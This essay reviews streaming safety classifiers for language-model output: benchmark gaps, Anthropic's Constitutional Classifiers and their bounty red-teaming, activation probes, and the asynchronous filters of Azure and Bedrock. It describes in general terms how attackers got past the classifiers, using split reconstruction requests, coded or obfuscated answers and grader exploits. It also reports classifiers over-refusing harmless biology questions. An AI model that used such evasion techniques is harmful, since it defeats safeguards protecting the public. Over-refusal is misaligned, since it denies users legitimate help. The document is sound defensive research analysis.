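In the comparison between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, the sentence marked as unsafe was the first sentence in 91% of the 813 responses. Harm began later in the other 73 or so, though in some of these it may have begun in the second sentence. StreamGuard was late on or missed about 60 responses. The overall rates don't show how many of those 60 were among the 73, so StreamGuard could have failed on most of the responses with a harmless opening or on none of them.

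The test therefore measures how well a guard recognises responses that are harmful almost from the start. It doesn't measure how either guard would perform on harm that appears late, as in the pesticide example, or whether forecasting helps there, where it should be most useful. The datasets that Einbinder and colleagues used apparently have the same gap.

Lenin and colleagues argue that this is typical, and that nearly every harmful response in ordinary collections is harmful from its first token. Their figures come from one collection, the 478,532 responses on which they first trained their guard, HaloGuard 2.0. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in that collection contained any safe text before the harm. A guard can score well on data like these by judging the user's request and ignoring the answer.

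To test whether their guard was judging the request rather than the response, the researchers built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. After ordinary training, the guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. A guard that relied on the response but often misjudged it should sometimes flag only the safe one, so the researchers conclude that theirs was judging the request. The response seems to have had some influence too, since the guard got 13.9% of pairs right.

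When this guard flagged a harmful response, the median flag came 40 tokens before the onset. Kavumba and colleagues' scoring would count such flags as on time. A guard that flagged every harmful request at the first token of the answer could therefore score 100% on a timing test made up of harmful responses. The false-positive test might not expose such a guard either, because most XSTest questions are harmless and a guard that judges requests well would not flag the answers.

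StreamGuard probably doesn't look only at requests. Its F1 score on WildGuardTest was 77.8%, and five out of six responses in that set are safe, many of them answers to requests that sound harmful. A guard that looked only at requests would raise many false alarms on them. But this evidence is indirect, and a test with matched pairs would measure the effect directly.

### Training a guard to recognise the turn

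Lenin and colleagues made several attempts to correct HaloGuard. They first relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false positives, but the share of harmful responses that the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard learned to treat whole topics as safe. Next they added pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same request, using one model to write the safe answers and another to write the harmful ones. The guard then handled 88% of the test pairs correctly, but its average F1 score on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. They suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise the two models' writing styles.

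In the final version, the same model writes both answers in a pair. The new training set has 106,043 responses, about half of them harmful, and 51% of the harmful ones begin with safe text such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The researchers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. In training, errors on tokens close to that point counted three times as much as errors elsewhere.

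A copy of the guard trained further on these data did worse on the public test sets than the original. The researchers therefore averaged the parameters of the two models and released the result. The averaged model raised the average F1 score from 72.8% to 83.6% and reduced false positives from 1,465 to 912 across 12,347 responses. It still missed 19.5% of the harmful responses, and on WildGuardTest the share it missed rose from 28.7% to 30.1%.

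Some of this improvement may be specific to those test sets. The researchers developed the new training data from the original guard's mistakes on the same six sets, though they screened out copies and near-copies of the test responses. They also chose the decision thresholds on one half of each set and tested them on the other, which gave 83.3%. But they split the sets only for choosing thresholds, so the training examples still reflect mistakes from both halves.

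Averaging also weakened the model's ability to detect harm that begins partway through a response, which the new data were meant to teach. In an earlier round of the work, onset recall, which measures this ability, was 72.6% for the further-trained copy but only 47.6% for the averaged model. The averaged model still had the higher F1 score on the public test sets, 81.0% against 76.3%, so choosing between the two by those scores would have favoured the model that was worse at detecting late-onset harm. Both onset figures are probably optimistic for ordinary use, because the same process generated the training data and the test pairs.

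## Red-teaming of a streaming classifier built for deployment

Anthropic tested its guards through red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike tests on recorded responses, red-teaming includes people who keep rewording a request until it gets past the guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence, which uses one guard model to check the request and another to check the response at every token and stop it at any point if necessary. Both models learned from synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. The prohibited content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

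### Predicting the whole response from each prefix

The output classifier is a language model with a value head, an added layer that turns the hidden state at each token into a probability that the complete response is harmful. It generates no continuations, so it can anticipate later text only as far as its training taught it to. The training loss for a response of T tokens is

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t from 1 to T.

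The label y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log pₜ for a harmful response and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far during training, and λ is its weight.

If pₜ is the value head's output at token t, the classifier learns to forecast, much as StreamGuard does. But this loss scores each token's prediction separately, so it barely penalises a single false alarm, even though one is enough to end a response.

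Sharma and colleagues therefore moved to the cumulative maximum, which sets pₜ to the highest output so far. Suppose the outputs at five tokens are .1, .1, .8, .2 and .1. The cumulative maximum is then .1, .1, .8, .8 and .8. If the response is harmless, the sum of the BCE terms rises from 2.1 to 5.0, because the false alarm now counts at every later token too. If the response is harmful, the sum falls from 8.7 to 5.3, because low outputs after the alarm no longer add to the loss.

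Training on the cumulative maximum gives a signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so the researchers started with the separate outputs and shifted gradually to the cumulative maximum over the first three quarters of training. They found that a value head was less accurate than a classifier that classifies by predicting the next token. They used the more accurate design for requests but kept the value head for responses because it made streaming simpler.

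### Attacks on the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten. The participants knew how the system was built. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

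An automatic grader compared each answer with answers from a Claude model without safety training. The lenient criterion required half as much detail as that model gave, and the strict one a similar amount. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions even by the lenient criterion, although nine answered more than six. By the strict criterion, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

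The classifiers therefore let through a fair amount of harmful detail, but no single strategy extracted all of it. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks that partly addresses this objection, since breadth is only one of its four factors.

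Sharma and colleagues justify the focus by arguing that a non-expert needs help with nearly every step of a long process. In their simple model, a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. The best participant's results were equivalent to getting full detail for 60% of steps and half for the rest, which gives an average success rate of 77% per step. At that rate, the chance of completing every step of a ten-step process is 7%, compared with 60% if every answer were fully detailed. This calculation treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker one try at each. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could recover from some mistakes by asking further questions.

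A bigger problem with the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so resistance at this refusal rate is weak evidence that a usable classifier would be robust. Payments also depended only on the lenient criterion, which gave participants little reason to pursue more detailed answers. On the other hand, the most successful reports mainly exploited the grader, with harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long answers, and the researchers think many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

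The researchers also reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different parts of the defence in place. By the lenient criterion, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time without safety training and 14% with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the streaming output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, but the input classifier accounted for most of the overall reduction. The 16% starting rate is low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

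### Automated tests of the later classifiers

The refusal figures usually quoted for Constitutional Classifiers come from a later system, which Sharma and colleagues tested automatically. They trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, added many more examples of permitted content, and limited the prohibited content to chemical weapons. The success rate of synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this increase wasn't statistically significant.

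Rates for different users vary widely around this average. In conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of requests that the model had not refused. They flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

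The estimated cost of running the model rose by 23.7%, almost entirely because the input classifier had to read each request. The sampled requests, including any attached text, averaged 19,323 tokens, while the responses averaged 607. Because both classifiers came from the same model, the output classifier accounts for roughly 3% of the added cost, or 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues calculated these figures from token prices, assuming that the output classifier reads each finished response once, so the estimate doesn't include any delay during streaming.

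Anthropic held a week-long public demonstration of this system on chemical weapons in February 2025, separate from the 3,000 hours of attacks, which don't apply to it. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal jailbreak. Some of the most successful strategies used codes to get past the output classifier. Immediate grading helped the participants, and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, although it could do so in a real service.

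### Text released before the stop

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues used the later classifiers and 10,000 responses to synthetic jailbreaks to check whether the output classifier acts too late. The complete system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When the output classifier blocked an attempt that the input classifier had missed, the researchers cut the response at the first token whose score passed the threshold, leaving roughly what a user would have received. A language model then compared each fragment with an unrestricted model's answer to the same question and judged 117 fragments harmful.

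The researchers report this as 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, including those that the input classifier stopped before the user received any text. The appendix doesn't give the number of responses that the output classifier stopped, which is needed to calculate how often the streaming check acts too late. The rate would be 2.3% if the output classifier stopped 5,000 responses, or 17% if it stopped 700.

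The system never blocked about 330 of the attempts. Even if all of them produced harmful responses, counting the 117 late stops as failures would increase the total by more than a third. Late stops are therefore a substantial part of the remaining risk for a streaming service, though they are a small fraction of all attacks.

The count also depends on what the judge considers harmful. In the earlier ten-step procedure, a fragment with the first three steps might contain too little detail to count as harmful, but an attacker could ask for the other steps separately. The attacks were also synthetic, and nobody designed them to extract as much harmful text as possible before the stop.

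The simulation assumes that the text stops at the flagged token, which didn't always happen during the red-teaming of the prototype. Because of an implementation error, participants could receive up to 128 more tokens, or about 100 words, after the output classifier flagged the response. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this error. The researchers don't count this report against the classifier, which had recognised the harm. That is fair to the classifier, but the complete system failed because the user still received the text.

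### Reading the response together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the separate classifiers. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them. An obfuscation attack makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has seen the request can understand it. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a GPQA test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

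The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request first, then reads the response together with the request, in batches of tokens as the model writes. A code word that looks innocent in the response is easier to interpret next to the request that introduced it, and a request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them.

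The exchange classifier was the input classifier, with no special training for reading responses. It could therefore have the fault that Lenin and colleagues found in HaloGuard, which mostly judged the request and ignored the answer. This would matter less for weapons, where cutting off a refusal does little damage, than for a topic where the same request can have a safe answer or a harmful one. Running the larger classifier on responses also took 50% more computation than the separate classifiers.

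### Screening with the model's own activations

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the protected model's activations as input. Activations are the internal values, including hidden states, that the model already computes as it processes each token. They estimate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

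To avoid isolated false alarms, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens during training. In use, they replace this with a running average like SEAT's, which requires storing only one number. Averages over much shorter or longer stretches worked less well.

The training loss also differs from that of the first system. If z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t before its conversion to a probability, that token's share of the loss is

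wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ), with the sum over all scored tokens s,

where τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1. Suppose a harmful response has one harmless-looking token with a score of −3 and one clearly harmful token with a score of 3. The first then gets about 0.2% of the weight. The probe can call the opening safe at almost no cost, as long as it recognises the harm when it comes. In a harmless response, a confident alarm gets most of the weight, so false alarms remain expensive.

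On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, this loss worked better than the cumulative maximum. It also moves the classifier from forecasting towards boundary detection. In the earlier example, the probe can rate A as safe and flag the text only at C. This avoids flagging the harmless AD but loses the early warning.

An early warning would help most with text that a service has already released, but the comparison on the fixed set can't show the effect of losing that warning. The researchers graded the harmfulness of the complete response but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, which they note may underestimate the success rate of attacks. The 117 cases from the cut-off test don't indicate how often the new probe would stop a response too late, because that test used the first generation's classifiers.

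In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange as well. The final score gives the probe a weight of .55 and the second classifier .45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination does better than either alone. But like the second model in *FreoStream*, the second classifier can't catch what the first stage misses and may let the user receive more text while it runs.

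Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms would have led to a refusal. The main advantage of two-stage screening is that the first stage can be sensitive without interrupting many people.

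### Results for the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by how often participants found a high-risk vulnerability, which they define as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table gives each system's computation relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
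|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and fairly easy to establish. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The reduction in refusals is less impressive than the company's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with an earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points, but that figure came from a different set of classifiers and a small sample. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the final system refused about a third less often, and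 both intermediate systems refused less than it did.

The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on one discovery in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the separate classifiers' rate, the final system's 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average. If discoveries are independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. However, the protected models, some of the questions and the payments also changed between the tests, so the difference may not be due to the classifiers alone.

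No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. For the system with two exchange classifiers, the programme also found no universal jailbreak that matched an unprotected model's level of detail, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A determined group with more time than the bounty hunters might therefore succeed against the final system too.

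Anthropic ran these tests on its own products and chose the questions, the grading and the definition of a serious failure. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their system for security reasons. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they can't repeat the tests without the classifiers and the attack data.

### Other laboratories and other topics

Google DeepMind also uses probes in its Gemini models to detect attempts to misuse them for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied only requests and left probes for responses to future work. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. This result supports two-stage screening, but it does not show that such screening can stop a response in time.

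In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did worse on long ones, where averaging scores over many tokens can mask a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score instead of the average helped. They say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Cyberattacks are also a harder topic for a classifier than chemical weapons, because harmful requests closely resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. Anthropic's refusal rates come from topics that rarely arise in ordinary conversation, so even a classifier that blocks too much affects few people. When Anthropic applied such classifiers more broadly to its more recent model, Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding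 AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the block.

When a Fable 5 classifier raises an alarm, the service sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, so a false alarm gives the user a worse answer rather than no answer. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses. According to its own tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about toxicology and virology still go to Opus 5, which would include many harmless ones like the earlier question about pesticides.

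## Streaming services that release text before or after the check

An implementation error let some of Anthropic's testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Microsoft and Amazon offer a similar delay as a setting. Both host language models that other companies build into their products, and they let those companies choose whether the safety filter runs before or after the user receives the text.

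### Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes its two modes. In the default mode, the service collects part of the response in a buffer and runs the filter on it. If the text passes, the service sends it to the user and starts on the next part, so the response arrives in chunks. If a chunk breaks the policy, the service withholds it, returns an error and ends the response. CARE also checks text in a buffer before releasing it, but it deletes text that fails and tries again. Azure's default mode can't take back earlier chunks if a later one makes them harmful.

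The other mode, the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and runs the filter in the background. When the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 170 words, which take a little over four seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. Many answers are shorter, so a user could receive an entire harmful answer before the signal.

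Two sample streams in the documentation, both recorded in 2023, show the delay. In one, the model answers "What is color?" in about 530 characters, and the filter's last result arrives after the answer is complete. In the other, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". By the time the filter reports copyrighted text, the service has already sent all of the roughly 990 characters that the result covers.

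The guarantee covers only violations the filter detects, and it gives little protection when harm builds up gradually, as in the earlier ten-step procedure.

The customer has to deal with text already on the user's screen. Microsoft recommends that the customer's application read the filter's verdicts and redact what it has displayed. Each verdict includes a check_offset, which marks how far the filter has finished checking. An application could hide everything beyond that position, but the user would then have to wait for the filter, as in the default mode. The user may also have read or copied the text before the application redacts it.

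In both modes, customers pay for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it. If the asynchronous filter flags copyrighted text late, that text may lose the protection of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which the company defends customers against copyright claims.

Microsoft originally restricted the asynchronous filter to approved, trusted customers because some harmful text might reach users, according to Zarfati (2023) in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*. An older Microsoft documentation page, *Content filtering*, still lists the filter as a preview that requires approval, with a window of about 1,000 characters. Any customer can now turn it on, and the window is still the same length.

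Microsoft suggests the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Developers may also switch to asynchronous mode simply to fix slow, uneven streaming. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the programming toolkit AI SDK, lists the asynchronous filter among the fixes that users have reported.

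Even the default mode doesn't guarantee that the filter has checked a response. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response carries an error message, but a developer who doesn't look for it may never notice that the filter didn't run. Microsoft's example is a response that isn't streamed, and the overview doesn't explain what happens if the filter fails partway through a stream.

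### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock Guardrails is the set of filters for Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS that offers models from several companies. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes nearly the same choice. In the default synchronous mode, Guardrails buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before sending them. In the asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a problem.

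AWS says the synchronous mode has "better accuracy" because it scans every chunk before the user receives it. This reduces the user's exposure to harmful text but doesn't make the filter better at recognising it. The AWS page also gives no limit on how much text the asynchronous mode can release before a scan finishes, whereas Microsoft commits to about 1,000 characters. The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, because masking has to happen before release.

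How often the filter runs affects both delay and cost. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default of one check every 50 characters for Bedrock's agents, which are models that can use other software. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes that much in about a fifth of a second. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks.

AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* explains why customers might want a longer interval between checks. A function of 5,000 characters needs 100 checks at the default interval but only five at 1,000 characters. AWS meters each type of safeguard in units of 1,000 characters and counts a shorter piece of text as a full unit, so with three safeguards the function uses 300 units at the default interval and 15 at the longer one. The longer interval makes the stream less smooth, because in synchronous mode the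 user would wait more than four seconds for each chunk.

AWS gives an example in which 15 developers' sessions together trigger 1,500 checks a second. Each session would have to write 5,000 characters a second to reach that rate. At 50 tokens a second per session, the total would be about 70 checks a second, which could still exceed a customer's quota.

For code, AWS recommends checking at a few fixed points instead of throughout the stream: when the user's request arrives, when the code is complete, and before the system saves it. AWS argues that the text doesn't cross a trust boundary until then. This is reasonable if code can do harm only once someone saves or runs it, since saving then counts as the release, but not if reading the text on the screen as the model writes can itself cause harm. AWS also describes a set-up that checks only the user's request and not the model's output.

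The sample code in the same guide cuts the output into non-overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters and sends each piece to the filter alone. If a password begins at character 995, neither piece contains all of it. This weakness also matters for ordinary text. In the earlier example, opening A could end one piece and C could begin the next, so the filter would never receive the harmful pair together. This filter is more limited than a greedy safety check needs to be, since a greedy check can use the whole prefix.

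### Evidence from documentation

Documentation is good evidence of a provider's options and defaults. Microsoft and Amazon both check text before releasing it unless the customer chooses otherwise. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the company's software library for adding guardrails also finishes all checks before showing any output by default. OpenAI calls the streaming alternative "fast but less safe".

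None of this shows how often harmful text reaches users. The pages don't give the share of customers who use asynchronous filtering, the filters' error rates, or the amount of text users typically receive before a stream stops. A configuration that looks safe could also produce poor results, because a filter that fails to recognise a harmful passage releases it in either mode.

To measure exposure, a provider would have to record how much violating text it had sent before each stop and have people review a sample of the responses that the filter passed. The nearest published measurement for a streaming classifier is a test by Sharma and colleagues. It simulated stopping responses at the flagged token, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a 1,000-character delay.

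### Finding a pattern that spans several chunks

The filter that Frost describes avoids the problem of checking pieces separately, at least for rules that consist of written patterns. It runs in the production code of Bee, an AI product of Frost's company. Each rule is a pair of patterns, and the filter withholds the chunk that would complete a pair, even if the two patterns are far apart.

Like a security automaton, the filter tracks its state, here the partial matches in progress. A fixed overlap between consecutive pieces wouldn't be enough, because a pattern can require two words on the same line with any amount of text between them, so a match can be longer than any fixed overlap.

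The main difficulty is the end of a chunk, where a word may or may not be complete. In the full version of the earlier demonstration with "color" and "shape", the text arrives in four chunks:

| Chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | "color" | Provisional match | No match | Release |
| "s " | "colors " | No match | No match | Release |
| "color " | "colors color " | Permanent match | No match | Release |
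| "shape" | "colors color shape" | Permanent match | Provisional match | Withhold |

The "s" in the second chunk cancels the first match. The space in the third chunk shows that the word is complete, and no later text can change this. If the filter had permanently recorded the first match, it would have blocked "colors shape", which doesn't contain the whole word "color".

The filter withholds the fourth chunk while the match for "shape" is still provisional. The next character would confirm or rule out the match, but the filter would have to hold the chunk back until that character arrived.

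Frost proves that its filter makes the same decision at every chunk, up to the first block, as a simpler filter that rescans the whole response after each chunk. This holds for any list of rules in the permitted pattern language, any text and any way of dividing it into chunks. The proof goes through the text character by character and shows that the stored state always contains exactly the partial matches that a fresh search would find. Both filters then combine the matches by the same rules and, if several pairs are complete, select the one listed first.

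The theorem compares the two filters on the same chunks, so it doesn't guarantee the same decision when the same text is divided differently. If "color shapes" arrives as one chunk, both filters release it, because "shapes" isn't the word "shape". If it arrives as "color shape" followed by "s", both block the first chunk. Frost claims that the design keeps the decision from depending on how an upstream system divides the text, which is too strong for patterns that depend on where a word ends.

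### Tests and running time

A proof about an algorithm doesn't guarantee that the program implements it correctly, so Frost also tested the code. The filter has Python and TypeScript versions, and the tests compared both with a full rescan at every chunk boundary. They covered 101,653 cases with the company's own rules. Of these, 100,000 came from dividing each of 10,000 generated texts in ten random ways, and 1,653 came from splitting 37 hand-picked matches at every possible position. The tests found no mismatches in these cases or in a further 100,345 with a public set of rules.

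These results are strong evidence that the programs agree on this kind of input, but weaker evidence that they share no mistakes, because one company wrote the filters, the rescanner and the test generator, and nobody outside it has repeated the tests. Operators can also run both methods on live traffic, and the system then blocks the text if the two disagree. Azure's service, by contrast, lets a request complete when its filter fails.

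Avoiding the rescan saves time when chunks are small. The table gives the median time to check a 16,384-character response on one computer. The rescan uses Python's standard pattern-matching software.

| Characters per chunk | Incremental filter | Full rescan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

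With 64-character chunks, doubling the length of the response roughly doubles the incremental filter's time but quadruples the rescan's. With 512-character chunks, the rescan is more than twice as fast as the incremental filter, because the standard software reads each character about 40 times faster and so can reread the text several times and still finish first. Based on these figures, the two methods would take equally long at about 200 characters per chunk for a response of this length. The incremental filter would probably be faster at Bedrock's default interval of 50 characters, and the rescan would probably be faster at 1,000.

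The difference hardly matters for a single user. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes more than a minute to write 16,384 characters, so even the slowest rescan in the table adds only about 1% to the total time. The saving is more useful on a server that handles thousands of streams at once.

### A correct filter with a narrow rule

Frost stresses that the result concerns only whether the filter enforces its written rules, not how much harmful text those rules catch. The company keeps its policy's four groups of patterns private, and Frost describes them as a small backstop to other safeguards. The filter misses paraphrases and words with letters replaced by similar-looking ones.

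The demonstration rule has the same limits. Even a filter that enforced it exactly would block a harmless sentence about a toy that teaches children color and shape, but release the same sentence with the British spelling "colour".
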